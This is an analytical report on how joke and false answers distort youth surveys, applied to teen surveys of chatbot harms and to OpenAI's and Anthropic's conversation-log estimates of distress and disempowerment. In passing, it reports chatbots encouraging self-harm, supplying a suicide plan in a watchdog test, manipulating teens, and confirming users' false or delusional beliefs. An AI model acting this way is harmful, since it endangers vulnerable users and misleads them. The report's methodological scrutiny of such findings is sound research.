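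High scores are suspicious because few people have several unrelated rare traits. If each of ten rare answers were true of 3% of students, and having one trait made none of the others more likely, about 0.3% of students would truthfully give three or more. In Wisconsin about 2% gave that many, roughly 240 students instead of the expected 30 or so. Real traits do cluster somewhat, so jokers may not account for the whole excess.

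High scores were also more common in some groups of students than in others. According to the University of Illinois, 11.7% of students who described themselves as lesbian, gay, bisexual or questioning (LGBQ) gave three or more rare answers, compared with 1.5% of heterosexual students. Removing the top 2% of scorers cut the gap in frequent suicidal thoughts between these two groups by more than two thirds. The corresponding gap between students with and without physical disabilities shrank by more than 80%.

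The American Educational Research Association's *Study* (2014) reports that the LGBQ–heterosexual gap in recent cocaine or crack use was 12 percentage points with the potential jokers included and 4 points without them. If the students removed were those with three or more rare answers, they made up 11.7% of their group, and removing them could lower its rate by eight points only if more than two thirds of them had reported recent use. That is hard to believe of any sizeable group of Wisconsin high school students, so most of these answers were probably false.

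The result for transgender students is less convincing. More than 25% of them reported frequent suicidal thoughts in the full sample, but less than 1% did after screening, about the same as heterosexual students. A drop this large suggests that the screen may have removed some students who were telling the truth. Robinson and Espelage's own 2011 study screened respondents using eight rare answers and still found more suicidal thoughts, bullying and truancy among sexual-minority students, as the university reported in *Bisexual teens at highest risk of bullying, truancy, suicide*.

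### Why a few jokers distort small groups

Suppose 10,000 students answer a survey, and 200 of them are adopted. The same share of adopted and non-adopted students, 3%, have used cocaine. One hundred of the non-adopted students are jokers who all claim to have used cocaine, and half of them also claim to be adopted.

The 50 false adoptees join the 200 real ones, six of whom have used cocaine, so 56 of the 250 students counted as adopted appear to be users, or 22.4%. The other 50 jokers are counted with the 9,700 honest students who are not adopted, and raise the rate there only from 3.0% to 3.5%. Adopted students therefore appear more than six times as likely to use cocaine as other students, although the true rates are the same.

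With the same 100 jokers but a larger group, the false difference shrinks:

| True size of the group | Cocaine use reported in the group | Reported by everyone else | Reported in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 22.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 5.4% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Jokers cause this by claiming two unlikely things at once, even if they have no grudge against adoptees. Robinson-Cimpian told Education Week that students may find it funny to say they are gay and, separately, funny to say they are suicidal, and that researchers then link the two answers. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* similarly argues that, in surveys generally, a person who gives one false answer is likely to give others, which creates correlations between unrelated things.

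The Conversation's *Potentially faulty data spotted in surveys of drug use and other behaviors* (2023) lists other small groups for which studies have found the problem, including immigrants and ethnic minorities. Users who say they are in love with a chatbot would be another such small group.

### Tests with national data

The Wisconsin students all came from one area, so Cimpian and others turned to the Youth Risk Behavior Survey (YRBS), which the CDC organises in schools across the United States. They first analysed state and district data from 2015, in a 2018 paper. Before repeating the analysis on the separate national sample, they registered their predictions in *Planned Replication Analysis Using the 2015 YRBS National Study*. The screener had seven items: height, asthma, visits to the dentist, and how often the student ate carrots, potatoes, salad and fruit. They expected the average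 LGBQ–heterosexual gap to shrink for both sexes, and to shrink most for outcomes with rarely chosen answers, as it had in the state and district data.

Cimpian and Timmer then ran a preregistered replication with 20 outcomes from the 2017 survey. Cimpian (2019) reports in *2017 YRBS Mischievous Responders* that removing suspected jokers could halve the gaps among boys overall. It eliminated all or most of the boys' gaps in fighting at school, driving drunk, and using cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. The effects were smaller among girls. A Finnish study, *Adolescents with same-sex interest*, also flagged more boys than girls. It excluded students who complained of at least six of eight physical conditions at school, such as noise and bad air, and said they brushed their teeth less than once a week. This removed 1.6% of boys and 0.4% of girls in comprehensive schools.

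The gaps shrank most for outcomes that few students report, as expected, because a small number of false answers can make up a large share of the reports of a rare outcome. This pattern doesn't prove that the false answers were jokes, since careless students who tick boxes at random would also distort rare outcomes most.

Cimpian and Timmer compared four methods, and the size of the effect depended heavily on which one they used. The largest reductions came from identifying suspect students with boosted regression, a machine-learning technique that can detect suspicious combinations of answers, and then removing them. Regression adjustment, which keeps every student and adjusts statistically for suspicious answers, changed almost nothing. One possible reason is that it estimates what those answers mean mostly from honest students, among whom eating many carrots doesn't predict heroin use.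 But without knowing which students lied, nobody can show that the method with the largest effect is the most accurate.

In 2025, researchers were still arguing over how to apply these methods. Delgado-Ron and others had tried a newer version and published a commentary. Cimpian, Timmer and Kim (2025) replied in *Guidance and Considerations When Performing Data‐Validity Checks*. They discuss how the two teams' applications differed and acknowledge challenges and limitations of the method.

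### Truthful students with unusual lives

Screening out students who give several rare answers also removes those whose answers are true. A student may really be blind and have two children. In the Finnish study, a neglected child at a run-down school could meet both conditions for exclusion. If such students are more common in the minority group, screening makes that group look healthier than it is.

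In *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, Phillips, Felt and colleagues, two of whom had previously published with Cimpian on mischievous responders, call this a fatal flaw. They cite research in homes, schools and medical settings that finds worse health among sexual-minority youth, and argue that honest members of this group will give more extreme answers. They especially object to screener items on pregnancy, carrying a gun to school and asthma, all of which other studies have linked to sexual-minority status. The plan for the 2015 national replication lists only asthma of these three, so the objection is weaker there.

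They also consider the cut-offs arbitrary. In the 2018 paper, the gaps did not change significantly until 10% to 20% of all the data had been removed, which is hard to reconcile with the Wisconsin result, where removing 2% was enough. Perhaps questions about carrots and salad distinguish jokers from honest students less well than questions about blindness and fatherhood, so researchers have to discard many honest students to catch the same number of jokers. Phillips and colleagues add that a smaller gap after screening is evidence that the screen works only if one already assumes that the smaller figure is right.

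Fish and Russell tested a 2014 article's suggestion that jokers were behind Add Health's findings on teenagers with same-sex attractions. They describe their two checks in *Are jokesters screwing up our data on gay teenagers*, published in The Conversation. One compared students' answers with their parents' and flagged glaring contradictions, such as falsely claiming to be adopted. The other counted improbable answers to ten items, such as involvement in two or more stabbings or shootings in the past year. Using both checks, they classed fewer than 2% of the students as mischievous.

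According to the abstract of Fish and Russell's 2018 paper, six known disparities remained after accounting for mischievous answers, including those in depressive symptoms, suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and cocaine use. The higher rate of suicidal thoughts among boys attracted to both sexes disappeared. Fish and Russell also found signs that this adjustment can make real disparities look too small, particularly for girls.

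The two sides roughly agree that about 2% of students are jokers, but they differ on whether jokers are more common among sexual-minority students. In Wisconsin, high scorers were almost eight times as common among LGBQ students as among heterosexual ones. In Add Health, students with same-sex attractions were no more likely than others to be flagged, so removing the flagged students could not change the comparison much. Both results may be right, because the Wisconsin survey was anonymous and online, while Add Health interviewed students at home. Phillips and colleagues suggest that home surveys may attract fewer inaccurate answers than school surveys. A low share of jokers in one survey is therefore weak evidence of a low share in another.

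Fish and Russell claim that more than 98% of youth told the truth, but their two checks cannot establish this. A student who falsely denies using drugs, or who lies about only one thing, would pass both.

Phillips and colleagues prefer the term "inaccurate responders" because nobody can know a student's motive without asking, and most researchers have never asked. But motive matters little for an estimate, because a student who falsely claims to be adopted distorts the comparison in the same way whether they are joking, bored or confused. Researchers did not need to know the motive to show, in the two Add Health follow-ups, that the claims were false.

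### Asking students whether they told the truth

Survey designers can also add questions solely to detect untruthful or careless answers. They can list a fictitious drug among real ones, much as Mercer asked adults about a social network that doesn't exist, or ask students whether they are telling the truth and paying attention. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues tested such validity questions in 2012 and found that students who failed them reported more risky behaviour than students who passed. MPR News describes a survey that ended by asking respondents whether they had told the truth, and 12% admitted that they had not.

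This 12% includes anyone who hid something, so it does not estimate how many students are jokers. Hiding lowers estimates of risky behaviour, whereas joking raises them. The University of Illinois notes that Robinson-Cimpian cited figures of up to 12% to argue that removing the top 2% or even 5% of scorers was not excessive. If most of the 12% had concealed things, the figure does not support removing students who exaggerate.

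Many teenagers conceal things. *Are Adolescents Sensitive About Sensitive Data?* (2025), based on a large school survey, found that students commonly worried about privacy and commonly admitted to inaccurate answers. A validity question, which asks students whether they answered honestly, can also misclassify them, because a student who was joking may claim to have been honest as another joke, and an honest student may misread the question.

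Phillips and colleagues recommend attention checks, such as an instruction to mark a particular answer. Every honest student can pass these, whatever their life is like. The checks catch students who aren't reading, but students who read the questions and answer as a joke will usually pass.

Machine learning can predict which students would admit to dishonesty, but not accurately enough to decide whose answers to delete. *Teens and Truth-Telling*, a preprint based on 176,966 Norwegian teenagers, reports a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 79.9%. If 12% of 10,000 students were dishonest, the model would flag 959 of the 1,200 dishonest students and 1,769 of the 8,800 honest ones, so nearly two thirds of those flagged would be honest. The preprint also looks for links between dishonesty and mental health, and a screen that relied on such links could remove students with poor mental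 health from a survey meant to count them.

### Answers that change in two weeks

Many wrong answers in surveys of teenagers aren't jokes. In 2000 the CDC gave the YRBS questionnaire twice, about two weeks apart, to 4,619 students at 61 schools. In *Truth or consequences*, Rosenbaum (2007) reanalysed 72 of the questions and found that, on the median question, 27% of the students who had first said yes later said no. For questions about the past month, some of this may be real change. But the median was still 23.7% for 15 questions about whether something had ever happened, where an answer can't truthfully change from yes to no.

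Totals can look stable even for the questions that students answer least consistently. About 8% of students reported in each survey that they had been pregnant or had made someone pregnant. But 45.3% of those who reported this in the first survey denied it in the second, while other students reported it only in the second.

Whether 8% is too high or too low can't be determined from these figures alone. Assume that errors on the two occasions are independent. If students who had been involved in a pregnancy always say so, the changed answers all come from false reports, the false-positive rate is about 3.9%, and the true prevalence is 4.2%. If instead nobody makes a false report, but students who had been involved say so only 55% of the time, the true prevalence is 14.6%. Both scenarios produce the reported 8% and the same share of retractions.

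Rosenbaum found that students' answers about whether they had ever had sex, had ever used cocaine or had seriously considered suicide in the past year were among the most consistent. But consistent answers aren't necessarily true, because a student who answers falsely as a joke can give the same answer two weeks later.

Privacy affects both underreporting and exaggeration. Brener and colleagues describe a study in which 36% more adolescents reported drinking in the past month on a questionnaire they filled in themselves than when an interviewer asked, while adults' answers hardly differed. School surveys also find more drug use than household surveys. Researchers usually consider the higher figures more accurate because they think privacy makes students more honest. This is probably right for drinking, which is common and which students have reason to hide from their parents. It is a much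 less safe assumption for something very rare, because anonymity in a classroom survey also makes it easier to give joke answers.

### The effect on overall prevalence

Jokers can create a difference of almost 20 percentage points between a small group and everyone else, as in the example of the 200 adoptees, but their effect on the whole sample has a low ceiling. If 2% of students are jokers, they can add no more than about two points to the share of all students who report something. Even in the worst case, in which every joker says yes, the share among the other students is

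(observed share − share of jokers) / (1 − share of jokers)

Suppose 2% of students are joking when they answer a survey. If 30% of all students report an experience, the share among those who aren't joking is at least 28.6%. If 3% report it, that share could be as low as 1.0%, and if 2% report it, it could be zero. Jokers therefore have little effect on a finding that many teenagers talk to chatbots for company, but they could account for much of a finding that a few per cent have harmed themselves on a chatbot's advice.

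This calculation covers only jokers, and screening them out corrects errors in one direction only. If half of the students who had harmed themselves denied it, the 1.0% who honestly reported it would correspond to a true prevalence of about 2%, and the screened figure would be about as far from the truth as the original 3%. For rare and shameful experiences, where errors in both directions are likely, researchers should publish the estimate with and without the high scorers, and the number of students who make up the difference.

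## What teenagers report about chatbots

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who run the Cyberbullying Research Center in the United States, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 and published the results in the *Journal of Adolescence* in 2026. According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, 60.2% had used a conversational chatbot at least once. The survey covered 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction, and 47.1% reported at least one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review for paediatricians, gives the survey's two most serious figures: 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% that one had encouraged suicidal thoughts.

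All of these are exposures, which don't necessarily cause harm. A teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to self-harm may have closed the app and thought no more about it. Hinduja nevertheless describes nearly half of young users as "experiencing harm".

### Users or all teenagers

The university's announcement gives two denominators for the 47.1%. One passage refers to nearly half of users, another to nearly half of "the teens surveyed". Users are almost certainly the right group. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, also gives the figure as a share of users. If 47.1% of all the teenagers had reported a harm, 78% of the users would have had to report one, since only 60.2% had ever used a chatbot. Multiplying each figure by 0.602 converts it to a share of all teenagers:

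| Reported experience | Share of users | Share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% | 28% |
| Chatbot asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | 19% |
| Felt manipulated or pressured | 23.1% | 14% |
| Chatbot encouraged unethical or illegal behaviour | 18.7% | 11% |
| Chatbot shared false information about them | 17% | 10% |
| Chatbot encouraged self-harm | 14.7% | 9% |
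| Chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts | 13.0% | 8% |

Nagata and colleagues present the 14.7% as a share of all adolescents, which overstates the true share by about two thirds. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a report by the American children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, contains a similar error. It found that 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 had seen something inappropriate, but its conclusion gives this as "one in six children". Only 67% of the children had used a chatbot, so the correct figure is 11%, or one in nine. Presenting a share of users as a share of all children always makes a harm look more common, because non-users have no chatbot experiences to report.

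A retelling can also misstate what happened. Gallagher first reports correctly that chatbots had encouraged 18.7% of users to do something unethical or illegal, but later wrongly describes the same 18.7% as teenagers who used role-play prompts to get around a chatbot's safety filters.

### How many false answers it would take

The published percentages allow a rough check of the 13.0% figure, though these calculations are not Hinduja and Patchin's. About 2,090 of the teenagers were users, and 13.0% of them is about 270 people. For a simple random sample of 2,090, the margin of error would be 1.4 percentage points either way. Weighting usually widens the margin somewhat, but sampling error can't explain why 13% of users would report a rare experience.

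False answers could account for most of the reports. If the true share were 1%, or about 20 users, and all of them reported the experience, the other 250 reports would be false. That would mean about 12% of users without the experience answered yes. When Pew asked adults in opt-in samples trap questions, 6% to 12% gave false answers, so 12% is high but possible in a bad opt-in sample. It would be very surprising in a good probability sample.

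How Hinduja and Patchin recruited their respondents therefore matters a great deal. The university's announcement calls the survey nationally representative, but researchers also use that phrase for samples of volunteers weighted to match the population on age, sex and race. The announcement leaves out the recruitment method, the question wording and any checks for false answers.

Jokers have more influence here than in a survey of all teenagers. A student who wants to claim that a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts must first claim to use chatbots, so the jokers gather among the users:

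| Jokers in the whole sample | Jokers among users | Share of other users reporting encouragement of suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 13.0% |
| 2% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 5.1% |
| 7.3% | 12.1% | 1.0% |

The table assumes that every joker claims both things, so it shows the largest effect jokers could have. If about 2% of teenagers are jokers, as several school surveys suggest, they could not explain most of the 13.0%. Explaining most of it would take many more jokers, or another kind of error as well.

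Another test is to compare Hinduja and Patchin's figure with the share of teenagers who discuss their troubles with a chatbot at all. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 for the research organisation RAND. In it, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, which works out at about 16% of those under 18. Hinduja and Patchin's 13.0% of users is about 8% of all teenagers. If chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts only in conversations about mental health, they must have encouraged them in about half of the teenagers who ever had such a conversation. But 92% of the advice-seekers found the advice somewhat or very helpful.

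The two results are easier to reconcile if much of the encouragement occurred in other conversations, such as role-play with a fictional character, or if the RAND survey missed many conversations. In Hinduja and Patchin's data, 49.2% of users had turned to chatbots for emotional or mental health support. Based on that figure, about a quarter of those seeking support would have had a chatbot encourage suicidal thoughts.

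Chatbots can give harmful replies to users who mention self-harm. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot's responses were harmful 44% of the time, and one included a suicide plan. The review also describes tests with simulated teenagers in which most chatbots provided crisis resources. The 44% is a share of replies to a tester who kept raising self-harm, so it can't be used to estimate how many teenagers receive a harmful reply.

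The 47.1% figure could also be too high because users with no bad experiences had 13 chances to report one by mistake. If each question had a 3% false-positive rate and the mistakes were independent, 33% of unharmed users would report at least one harm, compared with 3% if the same users made all the mistakes.

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, teenagers who reported one experience tended to report others. The shares for the six individual experiences in the first table add up to about 119%, so the 47.1% of users who reported any of them reported about 2.5 on average. If the six were unrelated, 74% of users would have reported at least one. Either a group of teenagers who spend hours with a badly designed companion app or a group who say yes to every question would produce this pattern.

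### Boys, 13-year-olds and heterosexual teenagers

Boys were more likely than girls to report many of the harms, and 13-year-olds reported several of them, including encouragement of suicidal thoughts, more often than older teenagers. Heterosexual teenagers also reported more harm than others. According to Florida Atlantic University, the researchers found this counterintuitive because earlier studies had found higher online risks among lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) youth.

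These differences could be real. Boys used chatbots more and were more likely to use them for romantic companionship. Use did not differ meaningfully by age, but 13-year-olds may choose different apps or be easier to pressure. Role-play could also explain some of the reports, since 85% of users had used chatbots for entertainment. For example, a teenager could truthfully report that a chatbot encouraged suicide if it played a villain in a horror story who told them to jump off a roof.

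Vague survey questions would have a similar effect. A chatbot asking for a user's age could count as having "asked for personal information", and younger users may be more uncomfortable with being asked or more likely to misread the survey question. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and this is generally more common among younger children.

Joke answers could explain part of the pattern, since screening in the school surveys flagged more boys than girls. But they fit the result for sexual orientation poorly. Many of the suspected jokers in the Wisconsin survey claimed a minority identity, and jokers like them would have raised the reported harm among LGBT teenagers. A few jokers also can't change the rate much in a group as large as heterosexual teenagers. Either the difference is real, or many people who described themselves in ordinary terms gave false answers,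 which seems more like carelessness or a habit of agreeing than joking.

Hinduja and Patchin's raw data could help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | What the answers would show if it were right |
|---|---|
| Real exposure | Reports rise steadily with use, and the gaps between groups shrink among teenagers who use the same apps equally often |
| Role-play | Reports of encouragement come mostly from users of character apps who want entertainment |
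| Vague questions | Mild and ambiguous harms account for most of the gaps, and free-text descriptions often don't fit the question |
| Habit of agreeing | The same teenagers also say yes to harmless questions and to statements that contradict each other |
| Mischief | The same teenagers give rare answers to unrelated questions, and the gaps shrink without them |

Some of these checks depend on questions that the survey may not have asked. The simplest, which needs only the 13 answers, is to count how many of the roughly 270 users who reported encouragement of suicidal thoughts also reported all or nearly all of the other harms. Another is to look at how often those 270 used chatbots. About 395 of the teenagers used one every day or nearly every day. If all the reports of encouragement had come from this group, more than two thirds of the group would have reported it, so many of the reports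 probably came from lighter users. The reports would be hard to believe if a large share came from people who had tried a chatbot only once or twice.

The RAND survey gives some support to the idea that some teenagers say yes out of habit. Hinduja and Patchin found that boys were more likely than girls to give every reason for using chatbots, including emotional support. McBain and colleagues found the opposite in the RAND survey, where 25% of female respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with about 14% of male respondents. The odds of asking for such advice also rose with age, which would be expected if older teenagers have more mental health problems. When boys score higher on every item, even where another survey finds girls well ahead, researchers should check whether the boys were just more likely to say yes.

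### Emotional support, friendship and romance

Surveys differ even on how many teenagers use chatbots. Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 64% used them, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. Thorn, a group that works against child sexual exploitation, reports in *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026) that three in four teenagers had used chatbots or AI companions. The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 in schools and found that 90% had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

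Definitions account for some of the variation. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (2026) counts ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI all as chatbots. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) asked only about AI companions, and its definition excluded tools such as homework helpers, according to slides by Robb, one of its authors. Many teenagers probably counted ChatGPT anyway, since 72% said they had used a companion, a higher share than had used any chatbot in Pew's survey a few months later.

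The differences are much larger for emotional support:

| Survey | Ages | What it counted | Published figure | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 13–17 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% of teenagers | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Teenagers | Using companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% of teenagers | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% of respondents | 19% |
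| Hinduja and Patchin | 13–17 | Using chatbots for emotional or mental health support | 49.2% of users | 30% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | 9–17 | Ever discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users | 32% |
| Jed Foundation | School students | Using AI when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed | More than half of students | More than half |

The Pew figure appears in Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). The 2025 Common Sense Media figure appears in *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, an article from CSBA, a school boards' association. The last row comes from The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

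Using the same denominator for every survey lowers Hinduja and Patchin's figure from 49% to 30%, but the results still range from 12% to more than half. Much of the remaining difference comes from how the questions were worded. The RAND survey mentioned almost the same feelings (sad, angry, nervous or stressed) as the Jed Foundation's, but it asked whether respondents had sought advice about their mental health. A student who is stressed about an exam and asks ChatGPT to explain a chemistry problem has used AI when stressed without seeking emotional support.

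The surveys differ more on friendship and romance. Hinduja and Patchin found that 60.1% of users had turned to chatbots for friendship and more than a third for romantic companionship, or about 36% and at least 20% of all teenagers. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, neither use exceeded 9% of teenagers. A British survey by Internet Matters (2025), an online safety charity, found that 35% of children who used chatbots thought that talking to one felt like talking to a friend. This doesn't measure how many went to a chatbot to find a friend, because a child who had used one only for homework could also agree.

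### Yes or no, or a list to tick

The format of a question can change the result as much as its wording. A survey can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each use, or it can show a list and ask respondents to tick everything that applies. People generally report more when they have to answer each question. With a list, they may stop reading after a few items or tick only the uses that seem most typical of them. But separate questions also give someone who says yes out of habit more chances to do so.

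In the terms used for survey error, separate questions tend to have both a higher sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate. Suppose that separate questions catch 90% of true cases and draw a false yes from 5% of other people, while a list catches 45% and draws a false tick from 1%. These invented rates would give:

| Format | True share 30% | True share 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no questions | 30.5% | 5.9% |
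| List to tick | 14.2% | 1.4% |

With these rates, separate questions give an almost correct figure for a common use such as emotional support, while the list misses more than half of that use. For a rare experience, the list gives a figure that is only slightly too high, while separate questions give one almost six times the true figure. A researcher who asks about common uses and rare harms in the same format should therefore expect at least one set of figures to be badly wrong.

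Asking children how often they use AI for something can raise the total further. In its 2026 survey, Common Sense Media asked how often children used AI for each of seven purposes and counted everyone who did not answer "never". It found that 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems, but this included 14% who did so less than once a month. Only 13% did so at least weekly. A child who once complained to a chatbot about a sister would probably choose "less than once a month", but might well leave "emotional support" unticked on a list of uses.

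The scale does not explain the whole difference from the RAND survey. About 8% of RAND's respondents asked a chatbot for mental health advice at least monthly. In Common Sense Media's survey, about 20% of all children discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least monthly, even though they were younger than RAND's respondents and RAND found less use at younger ages. The wording probably explains most of that gap, because "personal problems" covers an argument with a friend and "mental health" may not.

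As far as these surveys show, no experiment has randomly assigned teenagers to answer the same chatbot questions in one format or the other, so nobody can say how much of the difference between 12% and 30% is due to format. Growth in use makes it harder to tell. RAND's estimate rose from 13.1% in 2024 to 19.2% in 2025, though the wording also changed slightly.

### One broad question about harm

The closest comparison for Hinduja and Patchin's reports of harm also comes from Common Sense Media, which asked chatbot users in its 2026 survey whether a chatbot had ever said or shown them something that they felt "wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone your age". This should cover sexual content, violence, insults and encouragement of suicide, but only 17% said yes. If a chatbot really had encouraged suicidal thoughts in 13% of users, and they had recognised this as wrong, they would make up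 about three quarters of the yes answers, leaving few for any other kind of content.

Some teenagers may not have thought of such a reply as inappropriate, especially if it seemed sympathetic. A broad question also prompts memory less well than 13 specific ones. Wording matters here too. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, about one in three users of AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, according to its announcement, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. "Uncomfortable" covers milder experiences than "wasn't okay", and companions may behave worse than other chatbots.

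The age pattern in the 2026 survey also differs from Hinduja and Patchin's. The share was 13% among users aged 13 to 15 and 21% among those aged 16 and 17, but these groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

The 2026 survey has the better-documented sample. The polling company SSRS questioned 1,204 children through parents who belonged to a probability panel. But the overall response rate, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out, was about 4%. SSRS removed only ten completed questionnaires, eight because the child's age or sex was missing and two because the respondent had rushed. These checks would not catch a child who gave false answers without rushing.

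Recruiting children through their parents probably reduces joke answers, but it may also make some children less honest, since they may have answered on a family computer with a parent nearby. When asked about inappropriate content, 6% of chatbot users chose "prefer not to say". If all of them had seen some, the total would be 23%. Among those who did report seeing it, 53% had not told a trusted adult, and a child who has hidden something from a parent has a reason to leave it out of a questionnaire that the parent might see.

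## What providers' conversation logs show

Nobody could check the teenagers' survey answers against the conversations they described, but companies that run chatbots can study conversations directly because they store what both sides wrote. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, have both used their logs to estimate how often people show signs of distress or delusion, or how often a chatbot encourages false beliefs. Their figures, most of them below 0.2%, are far lower than those from the surveys, and they also count different things.

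### From stored conversations to a percentage

To make such an estimate, a company takes a random sample of users, conversations or messages from a stated period. Its researchers define what they are looking for, with examples of what counts and what doesn't. A classifier applies the definition to the whole sample, and people label some of the same texts to find out how often the classifier is wrong. The researchers then add up the labels. If they want a share of users, they also have to decide how many flagged messages a user must have to be counted.

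The definition of a harm affects the count as much as a question's wording affects a survey, and a classifier's mistakes distort the total just as false answers would. But logs include conversations that people have forgotten or would be ashamed to mention. They still rely partly on self-report, because the classifier has only what users typed. For example, the count includes a teenager who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan to see how it will react.

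### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, gives these estimates:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
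| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts the shares into 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the total number of people could be between 1.2 million and almost 3 million.

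The figures for a whole year could be much higher, depending on whether the same users are affected each week. If the total user base stays the same, the yearly share for suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15% (the same users every week) to 7.8% (different users every week, or 52 × 0.15%). OpenAI could narrow this range by following accounts over time.

The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because people in distress also write about other things. If users with heightened attachment send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows it (0.03/0.15). If they send five times as many, about one in 25 does. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure uses a broader definition.

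A small error rate for messages can become a large one for users. Suppose users send 30 messages a week, one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000 for psychosis or mania. Only a tenth of the flagged messages would be mistakes. But with 30 messages per user, the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.03% of users, more than two fifths of the reported 0.07%.

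In its announcement, OpenAI does not give its rule for counting users or the error rates of its classifiers. It reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, but this does not measure how well the classifiers detect distress.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week in December 2025 on the consumer version of Claude. It studied disempowerment, which it defines as a person's beliefs becoming inaccurate, or their judgements or actions no longer matching their own values.

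A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these on a four-level scale, from none to severe, for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: distorting their view of reality, making moral judgements for them, or taking over their decisions. It also rated four circumstances that might increase the danger, such as the user's vulnerability.

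Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. Severe vulnerability, which includes acute crises and imminent danger, appeared in about one in 300 conversations.

These figures depend heavily on where the researchers drew the line between moderate and severe. They instructed the classifier to rate a case as severe if the chatbot agrees with a long series of claims about a global conspiracy. A case is only moderate if the chatbot tells a user once that a neighbour may well be spying through the television, or confirms a badly wrong statistic about police shootings. The researchers report about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, or 0.48% of the sample. That is six times the figure for severe cases alone, but it includes ordinary factual errors as well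 as possible delusions.

Rates also varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations. If people had twice as many software conversations and the same number of others, the overall rate would fall by more than a quarter without anyone being better off. For someone worried about relationship advice, the rate for that topic is more useful than the average.

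The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed or supplied false beliefs, whether or not the user was ill.

### Potential and actualised disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user truly values or does next. They compare this potential to that of a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling treatment and information but often doesn't. In this report's terms, potential is a form of exposure.

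Disempowerment is actualised when the person adopts the false belief, or judges or acts against their own values. The researchers looked for evidence of this in the conversation itself, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018%, but no cases of actualised distortion of moral judgements.

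The 720 conversations with actual reality distortion are about a tenth of the 7,200 with moderate or severe potential for it. This is a better comparison than 0.048% with 0.076%, which gives nearly two thirds, because the 0.076% covers only severe cases and the researchers checked moderate ones as well.

Actualised distortion is closer to realised harm than potential distortion is, but it isn't the same as harm. Some users ended relationships or lost money, while others cancelled subscriptions. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended.

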